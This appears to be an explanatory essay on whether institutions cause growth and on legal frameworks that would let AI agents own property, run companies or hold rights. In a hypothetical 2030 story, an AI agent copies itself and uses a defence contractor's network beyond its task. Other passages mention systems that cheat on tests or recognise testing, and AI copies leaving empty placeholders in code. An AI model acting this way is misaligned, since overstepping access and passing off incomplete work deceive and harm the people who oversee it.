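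Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) reply that Albouy discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite plentiful evidence about European deaths there. They also accuse him of classifying campaigns inconsistently, and report that their results become stronger when they limit the influence of extreme mortality rates. In an earlier reply (2008), they had argued that there was no systematic way to distinguish campaign rates from barracks rates.

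Albouy's result does not show that institutions are unimportant, because even a real relationship could be hard to detect with only 28 countries left. It does undermine the precision of the original estimate. West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand, but regions with such different death rates also differ in climate, trade and history. To separate the effect of institutions from the effects of those differences, the study needs reliable differences in mortality between otherwise similar countries, and its data are weakest for those comparisons.

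### Did the settlers bring skills instead?

Another objection would remain even with better mortality figures. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer argue that settlers brought education and skills as well as institutions, and later built schools. If skills raised incomes, settler mortality would predict income even if courts and parliaments made no difference. In their estimates, schooling predicted income but limits on rulers did not.

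Glaeser and colleagues also doubt that the usual ratings measure institutions. A rating of how safe investments are reflects what a government has done, so a dictator who chooses to leave investors alone will score well. In the data for the 2001 study, Singapore and Australia have the same rating, 9.32, although one party has governed Singapore since 1959. They conclude that poor countries often start to grow under dictators who choose good policies, and acquire better political institutions later.

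Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego replied in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014). They used the historical presence of Protestant missionaries, who founded many schools, as a separate source of differences in education. With this adjustment, the estimated effect of schooling shrank to about what studies of individual workers find, while the effect of institutions remained. They also found no sign that the early settlers of North America were better educated than the Spanish conquerors of Latin America.

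A rough calculation supports them. If each extra year of school makes a worker about 10% more productive, Chileans would need about 26 more years of schooling than Nigerians for schooling alone to explain the income gap between the two countries. The calculation would understate the importance of skills if a few experts make many other people more productive, as the mechanics who built England's textile machinery did.

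Whether institutions preceded growth in China depends on what counts as an institution. Formal legal protection of private property came after a quarter of a century of rapid growth, with a constitutional amendment in 2004 that declared lawful private property inviolable and a general property law in 2007. But farming households were assured in practice of keeping part of their harvest at the start of that growth, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when officials began to let them keep what they grew beyond a quota.

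### A line across Korea

Korea allows a comparison that does not rely on old mortality records. In August 1945, two American officers used a map to choose the 38th parallel as the line between the Soviet and American occupation zones. Koreans on both sides shared a language and much the same history, and the North had more of the heavy industry. The North then adopted state ownership and central planning, while the South kept private property and markets, though its government directed much of the investment. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per head in 2023 was about 30 times higher in the South than in the North.

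The two Koreas also differed in their allies, foreign aid and access to trade, but some of those differences resulted from the North's political system. A gap this large seems unlikely to have arisen if both halves had kept the same institutions. The comparison is less informative about moderate differences, such as those between France and Britain in 1750, because few countries have had institutions as restrictive as North Korea's.

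Korea also supports part of Glaeser and colleagues' argument. South Korea's rapid growth began in the 1960s under Park Chung-hee, a general who had seized power, and the country held a free presidential election only in 1987. Its growth required private property and firms that could keep their profits, but not a parliament strong enough to restrain the ruler, which North and Weingast thought mattered in England after 1688.

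### Reforms that came with the French army

French armies occupied much of western Germany after the Revolution of 1789. They or the governments they installed abolished serfdom and the guilds, which had controlled who could practise a trade, and introduced a civil code that treated citizens as legal equals. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson used the occupation as a natural experiment. The French chose territories mainly for military and political reasons, so growth is unlikely to have caused the reforms.

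The study measures prosperity by the share of people who lived in towns, because most of these territories have no reliable income figures. Places that France occupied for longer later urbanised faster, mainly after 1850. If imposed reforms usually failed, these places might have urbanised more slowly.

The evidence covers only about twenty territories, and the reforms arrived together, so the study cannot show whether the guild reforms or the court reforms mattered more. Western Germany also had the Ruhr's coal. Saxony, one of the first German regions to industrialise, did so without French rule. The economic historians Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley (2016) dispute the study's account of the reforms and its causal conclusion.

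For several decades the new rules seem to have made little difference to the growth of towns. They became valuable when railways and factories spread, because people in the reformed territories could move into new trades and start new firms more easily. If the study is right, this delay suggests that good institutions helped a region use industrial technology once it existed, but did not create the technology.

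### Good rules without growth

Gregory Clark, who found no change in the safety of English property in 1688, makes a broader argument in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) by judging medieval England against the policies that international lenders recommend to poor countries. Taxes were low, prices were fairly stable, the government had little debt, and people bought and sold land freely. By these standards, England in 1300 did better than many rich countries do today, yet its income per head hardly grew for centuries.

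The comparison leaves out serious faults. Much of the population was still unfree in 1300, though Clark argues that custom limited what lords could take from them. Violent crime was common, and there were no patents to reward inventors. Still, if secure property and low taxes were enough to start modern growth, it should have started much earlier.

Clark's evidence can be reconciled with the study of former colonies. In 1995, a poor country with secure property rights could import machines, medicines and engineering knowledge developed elsewhere. Medieval England had no richer country to borrow them from. Good institutions could therefore have had large effects in the twentieth century and small ones in the fourteenth.

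Deirdre McCloskey argues that institutions are necessary for growth but have only a weak effect on it. Like Mokyr, she argues that the gains from better courts or lower tariffs, at best a doubling of income, are far too small to explain a roughly thirtyfold rise in the richest countries since 1800. She also points out that New Zealand ranked first and Italy 67th on an index of honest government in 2010, yet the two countries had almost the same income per head. A defender of institutions could reply that Italian incomes hardly grew between 2000 and 2019.

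McCloskey's argument about size is convincing for countries that already use the best techniques but less so for others, because bad institutions can keep a country from using techniques that exist elsewhere. North Korea produces about a thirtieth as much per person as South Korea, so even if institutions are a weak force in McCloskey's sense, they can still make an enormous difference when they work against growth.

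### When growth changes the rules

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu describes institutions and growth as influencing each other. In his account, political institutions and the distribution of wealth determine who has power, and powerful people choose the economic rules. Those rules affect how much the country produces and who gets it, which changes the distribution of power in the next period.

Growth can therefore make institutions better or worse. In Venice in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, a few rich families used their wealth to take over politics and shut out newcomers, which ended a period of innovation. By 1900, companies such as Standard Oil had gained similar influence in the United States, but voters and politicians responded with antitrust laws and an income tax.

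A short model in the lecture explains why rulers might block a technology that would make their country richer. Suppose the ruling group gets C a year if it blocks the technology. If it allows the technology, it gets A a year while it stays in power, but after the first year it may lose power for good, with probability p, and then get only B. Let δ be the value it places today on a pound next year. The group is better off blocking the technology when

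A − C < δ·p·(A − B).

Suppose A is 12, C is 10, B is 4 and δ is 0.9. If the group has an even chance of losing power, the right side is 3.6, which exceeds the gain of 2, so the group blocks the technology. If the chance is one in five, the right side is 1.44 and the group allows it. Rulers who care more about the future have a higher δ, so they are more likely to block the technology. Acemoglu uses this reasoning to explain why the Russian and Habsburg Empires were slow to build railways and factories, which their governments associated with revolution.

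He is less definite about how industrialisation began in Britain. English institutions may have become open enough that nobody could stop innovation, or science may already have been producing useful advances, which better institutions then helped people exploit. He also accepts that changing attitudes encouraged ordinary people to try to rise through business and invention, which brings him closer to McCloskey. In the 2000 working-paper version of the colonial study, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attributed about three-quarters of income differences among former colonies to institutions. In the lecture, which uses different data, the figure is perhaps as much as 51%.

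Acemoglu thinks AI could be a critical juncture, a disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions grow into large differences in prosperity. If companies use AI to make workers more productive, output could rise and most people could share in the gains. If they use it mainly to replace workers before it can do their jobs well, he expects most workers to be worse off and thinks output could fall. He worries that technology leaders favour automation partly because they regard workers as dispensable.

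Output would fall only where AI does a job less efficiently than people. That condition is hard to reconcile with projects like the rewriting of Bun, though it may hold for some customer service or office work. Acemoglu's concern about who benefits applies even if AI is good at the work, since people replaced by a very capable system could lose both their wages and their bargaining power. But he doesn't test these claims about AI in the lecture, and he describes the framework behind them as embryonic.

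### What each answer would imply for AI

If better institutions cause growth at every income level, countries would need the right ones before AI could make them much richer. The colonial study offers little help in choosing them. Acemoglu and colleagues treat institutions largely as a "black box", and their rating measures how safe investments are from seizure. It doesn't cover liability for an AI agent's mistakes or permission to build a power line. The United States already has the maximum score of 10, so the study is more relevant to countries like Nigeria, where fear of seizure could deter investors from building data centres even if AI systems could do useful work there.

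If institutions mostly follow growth, countries could begin an AI takeoff with the laws they have and improve them later. How soon they would do so depends on what makes institutions change. South Korea's economy grew rapidly for about 25 years before the election of 1987, doubling roughly three times. If people demand better government once they reach a certain income, an economy that doubled every year might reach that income in three years. If the change requires a new generation of voters and politicians, it would still take about 25 years, and the economy would double 25 times under the old rules.

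If institutions matter mainly when they are bad enough to prevent growth, those of today's rich countries are already good enough. These countries protect investors, enforce contracts and let new firms enter most markets. This answer fits Korea and medieval England better than the others do, and it suggests that a lack of basic property rights will not stop an AI takeoff from starting in a rich country. The German reforms are a reason for caution, because rules that had made little visible difference for decades became important when a new technology arrived. A country could also fail later, as Venice did, if the owners of AI became powerful enough to keep competitors out.

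The spread of AI should produce better evidence on whether institutions cause growth than anyone has for 1750. Firms in many countries can buy access to the same models on the same day, so economists can compare how quickly firms adopt them under different laws and check whether a change in the law speeds up adoption.

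## Whether an AI agent can own property, contract and run a firm

Investors in rich countries can already rely on courts and secure property. The law gives these protections to legal persons, meaning people and organisations such as companies. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out that a nonhuman autonomous system is not a legal person. An AI agent is therefore a thing that somebody owns or rents, and it lacks legal capacity, which is the power to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

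An AI agent's acts legally count as acts of the person or company using it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

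Software can also form contracts for its user. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which the "electronic agents" of two parties can make a binding contract even if no human reviews the terms. If a wholesaler's AI agent ordered 500 chairs overnight and a furniture maker's agent accepted, the two firms would have a contract. If the wholesaler's agent ordered too many chairs, the wholesaler would normally bear the loss, unless the seller should have recognised the order as a mistake.

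### What a company adds

Under these rules, people who let an agent trade for weeks without supervision may risk everything they own on decisions they never see. They can limit that risk by trading through a company. Suppose a dealer puts $50,000 into a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company with very flexible internal rules, and has an AI agent buy and resell used machinery on the company's behalf. If the agent's bad deals leave the company owing $300,000, the creditors can normally take the company's assets but not the dealer's house. Shareholders in Britain's early railways usually had the same protection.

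The separation also helps the company's customers. The dealer's personal creditors cannot directly take the machinery, and a customer with a complaint can sue the same company even if the dealer has since switched to another AI model or sold the business.

Limited liability has exceptions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that courts can make owners pay a company's debts if the owners gave it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners also remain liable for their own wrongdoing, such as ordering the agent to deceive a buyer.

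Delaware law requires the directors of a corporation to be human, but LLC law is looser. An LLC's owners can write an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the output of a program. They can therefore give an AI agent practical control of the business today. They can also take that control back by rewriting the agreement, so the agent has no independent power.

### A company without members

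In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern suggested removing the human owner. A founder forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that leaves the company's decisions to software. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company and then resigns. The software now directs a company that can own property, make contracts and go to court, and no member can overrule it. The software does not need to be very intelligent, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

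The founder's resignation is the disputed step, because it leaves the company without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

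Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly lets a company survive for a time without members. This is a good answer to the definitional argument, but a judge could still decide that the law lets a company go without members only while somebody finds a new one, and that doing so for a thousand years would be an abuse of the law.

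Bayern suggests other routes in case that happens. The founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other and resign from both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no every time. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the software would stay in control. Only one state would have to accept such an arrangement, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Brensing (2026) is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union.

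Other scholars object more to the result than to the legal reasoning. In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's proposal. According to Arbel and his co-authors, LoPucki expects companies run by algorithms to be useful mainly for crime, and worries that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least.

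There is also little commercial reason to form such a company, because a founder who resigns gives up any claim to the profits. Bayern sees this as an advantage, since no owner can then take the company's money for selfish reasons. The arrangement might suit a charity, or a criminal who wanted to hide. An investor who wants an AI agent to run a business can remain the owner, so AI-driven growth does not depend on whether Bayern is right.

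### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered, is considering a new type of company. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in which an AI agent manages the business and makes its everyday decisions. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run it and appoint another within 30 days.

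Each AIC would have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, and an AIC that lost its member would have to close. These rules exclude Bayern's memberless company and his pair of companies that own each other. But the member can be a company, so there may be several companies between the AIC and the responsible human. During the trial period, an individual could not apply directly, because the draft allows only organisations to apply.

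The member would have to keep the company adequately capitalised, with assets greater than its debts plus a minimum amount, and at least that minimum held in cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $100,000, a company with debts of $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash.

If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it caused harm, the member would not have to pay its debts, with two main exceptions. The member would be liable if they used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if they let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

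Another section of the draft could weaken this protection. It requires the member to add whatever capital the company needs to be adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. If a court ordered the company in the example to pay $2 million, the company would no longer be adequately capitalised. Read literally, the section could then make the member pay the whole $2 million despite limited liability. The General Assembly would need to make clear which rule takes priority, since investors will want to know how much they can lose.

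Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen. If an agent sold a crane and had a report in its files that the crane's arm was cracked, the buyer would not have to prove that the agent understood the report. The presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts. The draft does not explain how a company could rebut it.

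The AI manager would have less power than supporters of the plan suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the company could sue at the agent's direction, but under the June draft only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name.

Delaware would test AICs in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court, would normally decide each application within 30 days. Applicants could not appeal to a court. The Chief Justice's role is awkward because disputes about these companies would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions parties can appeal to the Supreme Court.

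Before doing business, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test that the state did not endorse. Officials could suspend a test immediately if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Each test could last up to 24 months, the sandbox would close after 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

John Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee, so both have an interest in the plan's success. They argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that without a legal home in the United States the agents will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. This argument is weaker for businesses that can already use an ordinary LLC, though those businesses do not have to log their agent's actions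 or warn their customers.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). It would need three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax and fees. Quinn also points out that the draft exempts many company records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge how the tests went. James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, has opened an inquiry into the plan.

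### Why it is hard to count AI agents

The Delaware draft assumes that everyone can tell which agent manages the company. Arbel and colleagues think this will often be difficult, and illustrate it with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI agent to improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another developer and sends small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can identify which AI agent approved the change.

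Investigators in such a case must find the human responsible, which is hard when the software has disappeared or given a false name. Arbel and colleagues think the law should also be able to penalise the AI system itself, because users often cannot foresee or prevent what it does. To do that, a court needs to know where one agent ends and another begins.

A single conversation with a model can run on chips in several countries, so physical boundaries do not help identify an agent. Copies of one model may have different instructions and work against each other, while models from rival developers may work as a team. An owner can replace an agent's model, memory and instructions one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Researchers cannot reliably read a system's goals from its internal numbers. Penalising a copy will not deter the guilty system if that system has no reason to care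 about the copy.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would have registered human owners and could hold property, make contracts and go to court. AI systems would run it with a secret digital key. The system holding the main key could give others limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100 before Friday. A bank would check each payment against a public register, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate, and refuse any that the permission didn't cover. Any act under a valid permission would bind the A-corp, whichever copy of the AI performed it.

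In their view, control of money would then sort AI systems into accountable groups. Suppose the system with the main key is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, and another system wants to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. The first would be foolish to give the second free use of the travel budget, though it might let the second compare taxi prices. A careful keyholder would share broad powers only with systems that had the same goals. If the keyholder chose badly, the A-corp would waste its money, lose access to computing power and fail. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with fairly consistent goals, and a court could influence it by taking its money.

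The first part of this proposal is practical because permissions of this kind already protect company software and bank transfers. They would also leave a record connecting each act to an owner, which would be useful even if AI systems had no stable goals.

The sorting argument is more speculative. It works only if the AI systems in charge care about having money later, which may not be true of an agent with a short task. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models respond to legal penalties, but a model that reacts to a fine in a short simulation may ignore one during a long project. They also concede that a human owner with different goals could withdraw the A-corp's money at any time, which would give the AI managers less reason to protect it. Competition removes companies that lose money, so it reliably removes harmful ones only if their victims can find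 them and win in court.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when they deal with the public. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's registration before it hits them.

### The case against AI personhood

Some objections apply to any legal status for AI. Brakel (2026) argues in *Should AIs be people too?* that companies would use AI entities as a liability shield. A firm could have such an entity take risks that the firm would not take itself, then let the entity fail when something went wrong. Brakel wrote the essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre also oppose rights for AI.

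Brakel adds that an AI system, unlike a company or a river, can multiply into millions of copies with nearly the same interests. If each copy had the rights of a citizen, AI systems could outvote people or flood public debate. It is also unclear whether losing money affects an AI system the way it affects a person. If it doesn't, holding the system responsible may leave nobody with a reason to prevent harm.

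The argument about voting does not apply to the AIC or the A-corp, which would have only the powers of a company. But those powers include some political speech. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising, so a company run by AI could probably do the same. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears very successful corporations with "no human behind" them that lobby politicians and sue people. Requiring every such company to have a human owner would address only part of this fear, because an owner may collect the profits and pay little attention to what the company does.

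Opponents have public support. In an American poll in June 2026, 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The same month, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, though he acknowledged that letting AI use its own judgement in unpredictable situations carries real risks.

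Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and legislators in Ohio and Kentucky have proposed bans. A ban on personhood may not stop an AI agent from running a company, because the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it. The Ohio bill, introduced in 2025, would also prohibit AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers, but this would be hard to enforce against a human manager who approved whatever an AI agent recommended.

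### A hundred companies with one defect

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a narrower economic objection, set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. An owner can create them at almost no cost and spread a business across many of them, each with little capital. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together.

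The following numbers are invented. An owner runs 100 AI agents and has $10 million of capital, which can go into a single company or be divided among 100 companies with $100,000 each. Each agent has a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of harm, so the average total harm is $1 million a year. In one version of the example, the accidents have separate causes and about one happens each year. In another, all the agents share a defect that makes every one of them fail in the same year, once a century. The average harm that victims have to bear themselves is:

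| | One company with $10 million | 100 companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | almost nothing | $900,000 a year |
| One shared defect | $900,000 a year | $900,000 a year |

If accidents happen separately, a single company can almost always pay in full. If the owner splits the business, the company that caused the accident can pay only $100,000 of the $1 million. The shared defect causes $100 million of harm at once, and the owner's capital covers only $10 million of it, however that capital is divided. Combining the companies therefore solves the problem of separate accidents but not that of the shared defect.

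Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage owners from creating huge numbers of A-corps. In this example the capital requirement would not discourage splitting the business, because the total capital required is the same for one company or 100. Registration fees might not be enough either. Delaware's draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so 99 additional companies would cost the owner $99,000 a year. With separate accidents, splitting the business would reduce the owner's average payments to victims from about $1 million a year to $100,000.

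The shared defect also weakens the owner's incentive to prevent it. Suppose safety testing costing $300,000 a year would remove the defect. The testing is worth paying for because it prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year. But the owner loses at most $10 million once a century, or $100,000 a year on average, and would save money by skipping the testing.

The model's developer is better placed to find the defect, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models. He compares them to banks that sell bundled loans to investors and often have to keep at least 5% of the risk. A developer that had to cover 5% of the unpaid $90 million would save only $45,000 a year on average by preventing the defect. One that had to cover all of it would save $900,000 a year and have good reason to pay for the testing.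 Zucca concludes that developers should bear nearly all of the loss that the users of their models cannot pay.

Ordinary capital rules would not solve this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under a similar rule, a developer would need no capital for a defect that strikes once in 500 years, and the rule would give the developer no incentive to make the defect rarer.

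Zucca does not rule out limited liability for AI entities. He would add together the liabilities of all entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to cover that harm. The Delaware draft sets capital requirements for each company separately and adds no liability for the developer. Its committee could refuse an owner who applied for a hundred companies, but it could not remove a defect in a model used by many unrelated owners.

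## Free labour, owned labour and the incentives of AI workers

An AI agent that manages a company keeps none of the profit, which goes to the owner. Russian serfs were in a similar position until 1861. They belonged to landlords, who could raise their dues after a good harvest. Economists have used the end of serfdom, and the end of slavery in the United States, to measure what an economy loses when workers cannot keep what they produce. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying AI workers rights would cause the same kind of loss.

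### Russia after serfdom

In 1858, serfs made up 43% of the rural population of European Russia, but their share ranged from 0.1% in Arkhangelsk province to 83% in Mogilev. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, used these differences to estimate the effects of abolition in 1861. They compared how much farming and industry improved afterwards in provinces with many serfs and provinces with few, allowing for each province's existing trend. For example, if grain yields had risen 20% above trend where nearly everyone had been a serf and 5% where almost nobody had, the estimated effect of abolition would be the extra 15 percentage points.

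This would mislead if serfdom had been most common in places with unusual prospects. In a 2017 draft of the study, Markevich and Zhuravskaya say they therefore also used differences that arose when Catherine the Great seized the Church's lands, and the serfs on them, in the eighteenth century. They found no sign that the serf provinces had begun to catch up before 1861.

Abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by 17.7% in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to the American Economic Association's summary *This land is my land* (2018). The gain was 16% in farming and 37% in industry. Three-quarters of the effect came within ten years, which suggests a change in effort, since new machines or schools would have taken longer.

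Before 1861, a Russian serf who harvested twelve sacks instead of ten showed his landlord that he could pay more the next year, which discouraged him from producing more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Emancipation fixed the dues, so peasants still paid rent but kept anything they grew beyond it. Farm productivity rose only in provinces where most landlords had been unable to commit to fixed dues. A later land reform cancelled almost half the gain, mainly because many village communes periodically redistributed the land, which gave families little reason to improve their plots.

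The evidence that serfdom held back output is strong, but the gain from ending it was modest compared with a growth takeoff. A gain of 17.7% over four decades is about 0.4% a year, and Russia remained a mostly rural country until the Revolution. Industrialisation also did not need free labour everywhere. By the 1850s, enslaved Americans grew most of the cotton that Lancashire's mills spun.

### Emancipation in the United States

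*One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) cites estimates that farm output in the American slave states fell by a third between 1860 and 1880, mainly because freed people worked less than their owners had forced them to. The paper still finds that emancipation brought a very large economic gain, because it counts the costs that slavery imposed on the enslaved.

Let r be the value an enslaved person produced in a year, w the value a free person produced and earned, and c the yearly cost that slavery imposed on the person. Freeing one person changes output by w − r and changes the cost of labour by w − c, so the net gain is

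(w − r) − (w − c) = c − r.

Hornbeck and Logan put w at $40 and r at $60, averaged over adults and children, so output falls by $20 for each person freed. The cost c is much harder to measure, and they value it in several ways. With 4 million people enslaved, the results are:

| Basis for the cost of slavery | Cost per person (c) | Net gain per person | Total gain relative to 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
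| Wages that landowners offered freed people for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus payment for the hours outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The value people place on their lives when they take risky jobs | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The highest estimate is based on valuing a life at $6,000, or 150 times a free person's yearly income, and converting this to a yearly cost at 7% interest. That estimate is very uncertain, but slavery is a net loss even under the lowest one. None of these gains from ending slavery would appear as higher GDP.

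In Allen, Chen and Naidu's (2025) model of the American economy in 1860, by contrast, ending slavery raises GDP by 9.1%, because freed workers leave farming and move north, where manufacturing and services expand. But about nine in ten black Americans still lived in the South in 1910, so a large part of that gain must have come late.

Slaveholders lose their profits in the same model, which helps explain why they defend a system that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a man produces 80 a year on an estate, consumes 30 and leaves 50 for his owner. In a town workshop he would produce 100 and keep it all. Holding him on the estate reduces output by 20 a year but earns the owner 50. In principle, he could pay the owner 50 a year for his freedom and still be better off by 20. But he has no savings, few people would lend to him, and the owner could take his money and refuse to free him.

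### The argument for AI rights

In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein apply this history to AI systems that can plan and work as well as people but are partly misaligned, meaning they sometimes pursue goals people do not want. By default, a company would own such a system and everything it earned, and could delete it if it refused to work.

Salib and Goldstein expect such a system to put in less effort, since extra work would not advance its own goals. It would also have little reason to invent anything. That could slow growth, because the models that predict explosive growth usually rely on AI systems improving AI. Owners may also resist some inventions, as slaveholders in the American South opposed machines that would have reduced the demand for slaves.

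Salib and Goldstein also expect owners to put AI systems to less valuable work than they could be doing. Free workers tend to move to better-paid jobs, which are usually more valuable to other people too, but an owned system does the work its owner chooses. They doubt, for example, that OpenAI would let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic. Finally, if an AI system cannot be party to a contract or a lawsuit, the law can affect it only by holding a human liable.

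Their remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and bring basic tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm). Letting AI agents manage companies, as they already can, would not be enough, because a human owner could still take the money. Developers could receive a share of their systems' earnings, so they would still have a reason to build them.

Some of their historical evidence fits the argument poorly. They note that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, but East German workers received wages. They also note that private plots on 3% of the Soviet Union's sown land produced 40% to 60% of its food, but families used these plots for high-value foods such as vegetables, meat and milk. Both cases are better evidence about central planning than about forced labour, and AI companies sell their services in competitive markets.

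### How long humans would wait to gain

Rights for AI systems would transfer some income from people to AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that faster growth would eventually outweigh the loss, even if AIs took half of everything. They give no growth rates, so the following ones are invented. If a is the share that goes to AIs, g the growth rate with rights and h the rate without them, human income breaks even after t years, where

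(1 − a)(1 + g)^t = (1 + h)^t.

Suppose AIs take half, and rights raise growth from 4% to 6%. An economy that starts at 100 reaches about 815 after 36 years with rights, of which humans get about 407. Without rights it reaches about 410, all of which goes to humans. Humans therefore break even after about 36 years, though they need a little over 50 years to make up the income they lost in the meantime. Other assumptions give very different waits:

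| Share taken by AIs | Growth without rights | Growth with rights | Years until human income breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 4.5% | 145 |
| 50% | 4% | 6% | 36 |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 12 |
| 25% | 4% | 6% | 15 |

The calculation assumes that rights raise the growth rate permanently. The Russian study found only a rise in the level of output, most of which came within a decade. If rights for AI systems brought a single gain of 17.7%, humans would benefit only if AIs took less than about 15% of output, however long humans waited. The argument therefore depends on the claim about innovation, because only continuing innovation could keep growth higher indefinitely.

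### Does an AI system need a wage?

Pay can motivate an AI system only if the system wants something beyond its task that money could help it get. People come to work with such wants, but developers shape an AI system's goals in training, and a system trained to want to do its task needs no wage. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun owned nothing, and neither did the OpenAI system that proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Some copies left empty placeholders in Bun's code, which looks rather like shirking, but Sumner dealt with this through new instructions and reviewers, not pay. Today's systems clearly do not need ownership to work hard or make discoveries, although systems with more lasting goals of their own might behave differently.

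Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyses AI using principal–agent theory, the economic study of what can go wrong when people delegate work. An employer who cannot observe effort can pay for results. An AI developer has options that no landlord had, such as giving a hundred copies of a system the same task and comparing their work, or retraining a system that performs badly.

Salib and Goldstein reply, in an essay for the Windfall Trust, that nobody knows how to train a system to have exactly the intended goals, and that watching and punishing a very capable AI would be harder and more expensive than controlling a person. This is a fair answer for a system that can recognise when people are testing it. But a misaligned system does not always want something that money can buy. For example, a system that learned to cheat on tests because cheating scored well in training would gain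 nothing from being paid.

Where an AI system does have lasting goals, the Russian evidence suggests a more limited remedy than full ownership. Peasants worked harder once their dues were fixed, even though they still paid them. A developer could likewise set a target and let the system use some computing time as it wished whenever it beat that target. Salib and Goldstein would object that an owner can break such a promise at will. An enforceable contract would solve this, much as parliamentary control made the Crown's promises to lenders more believable.

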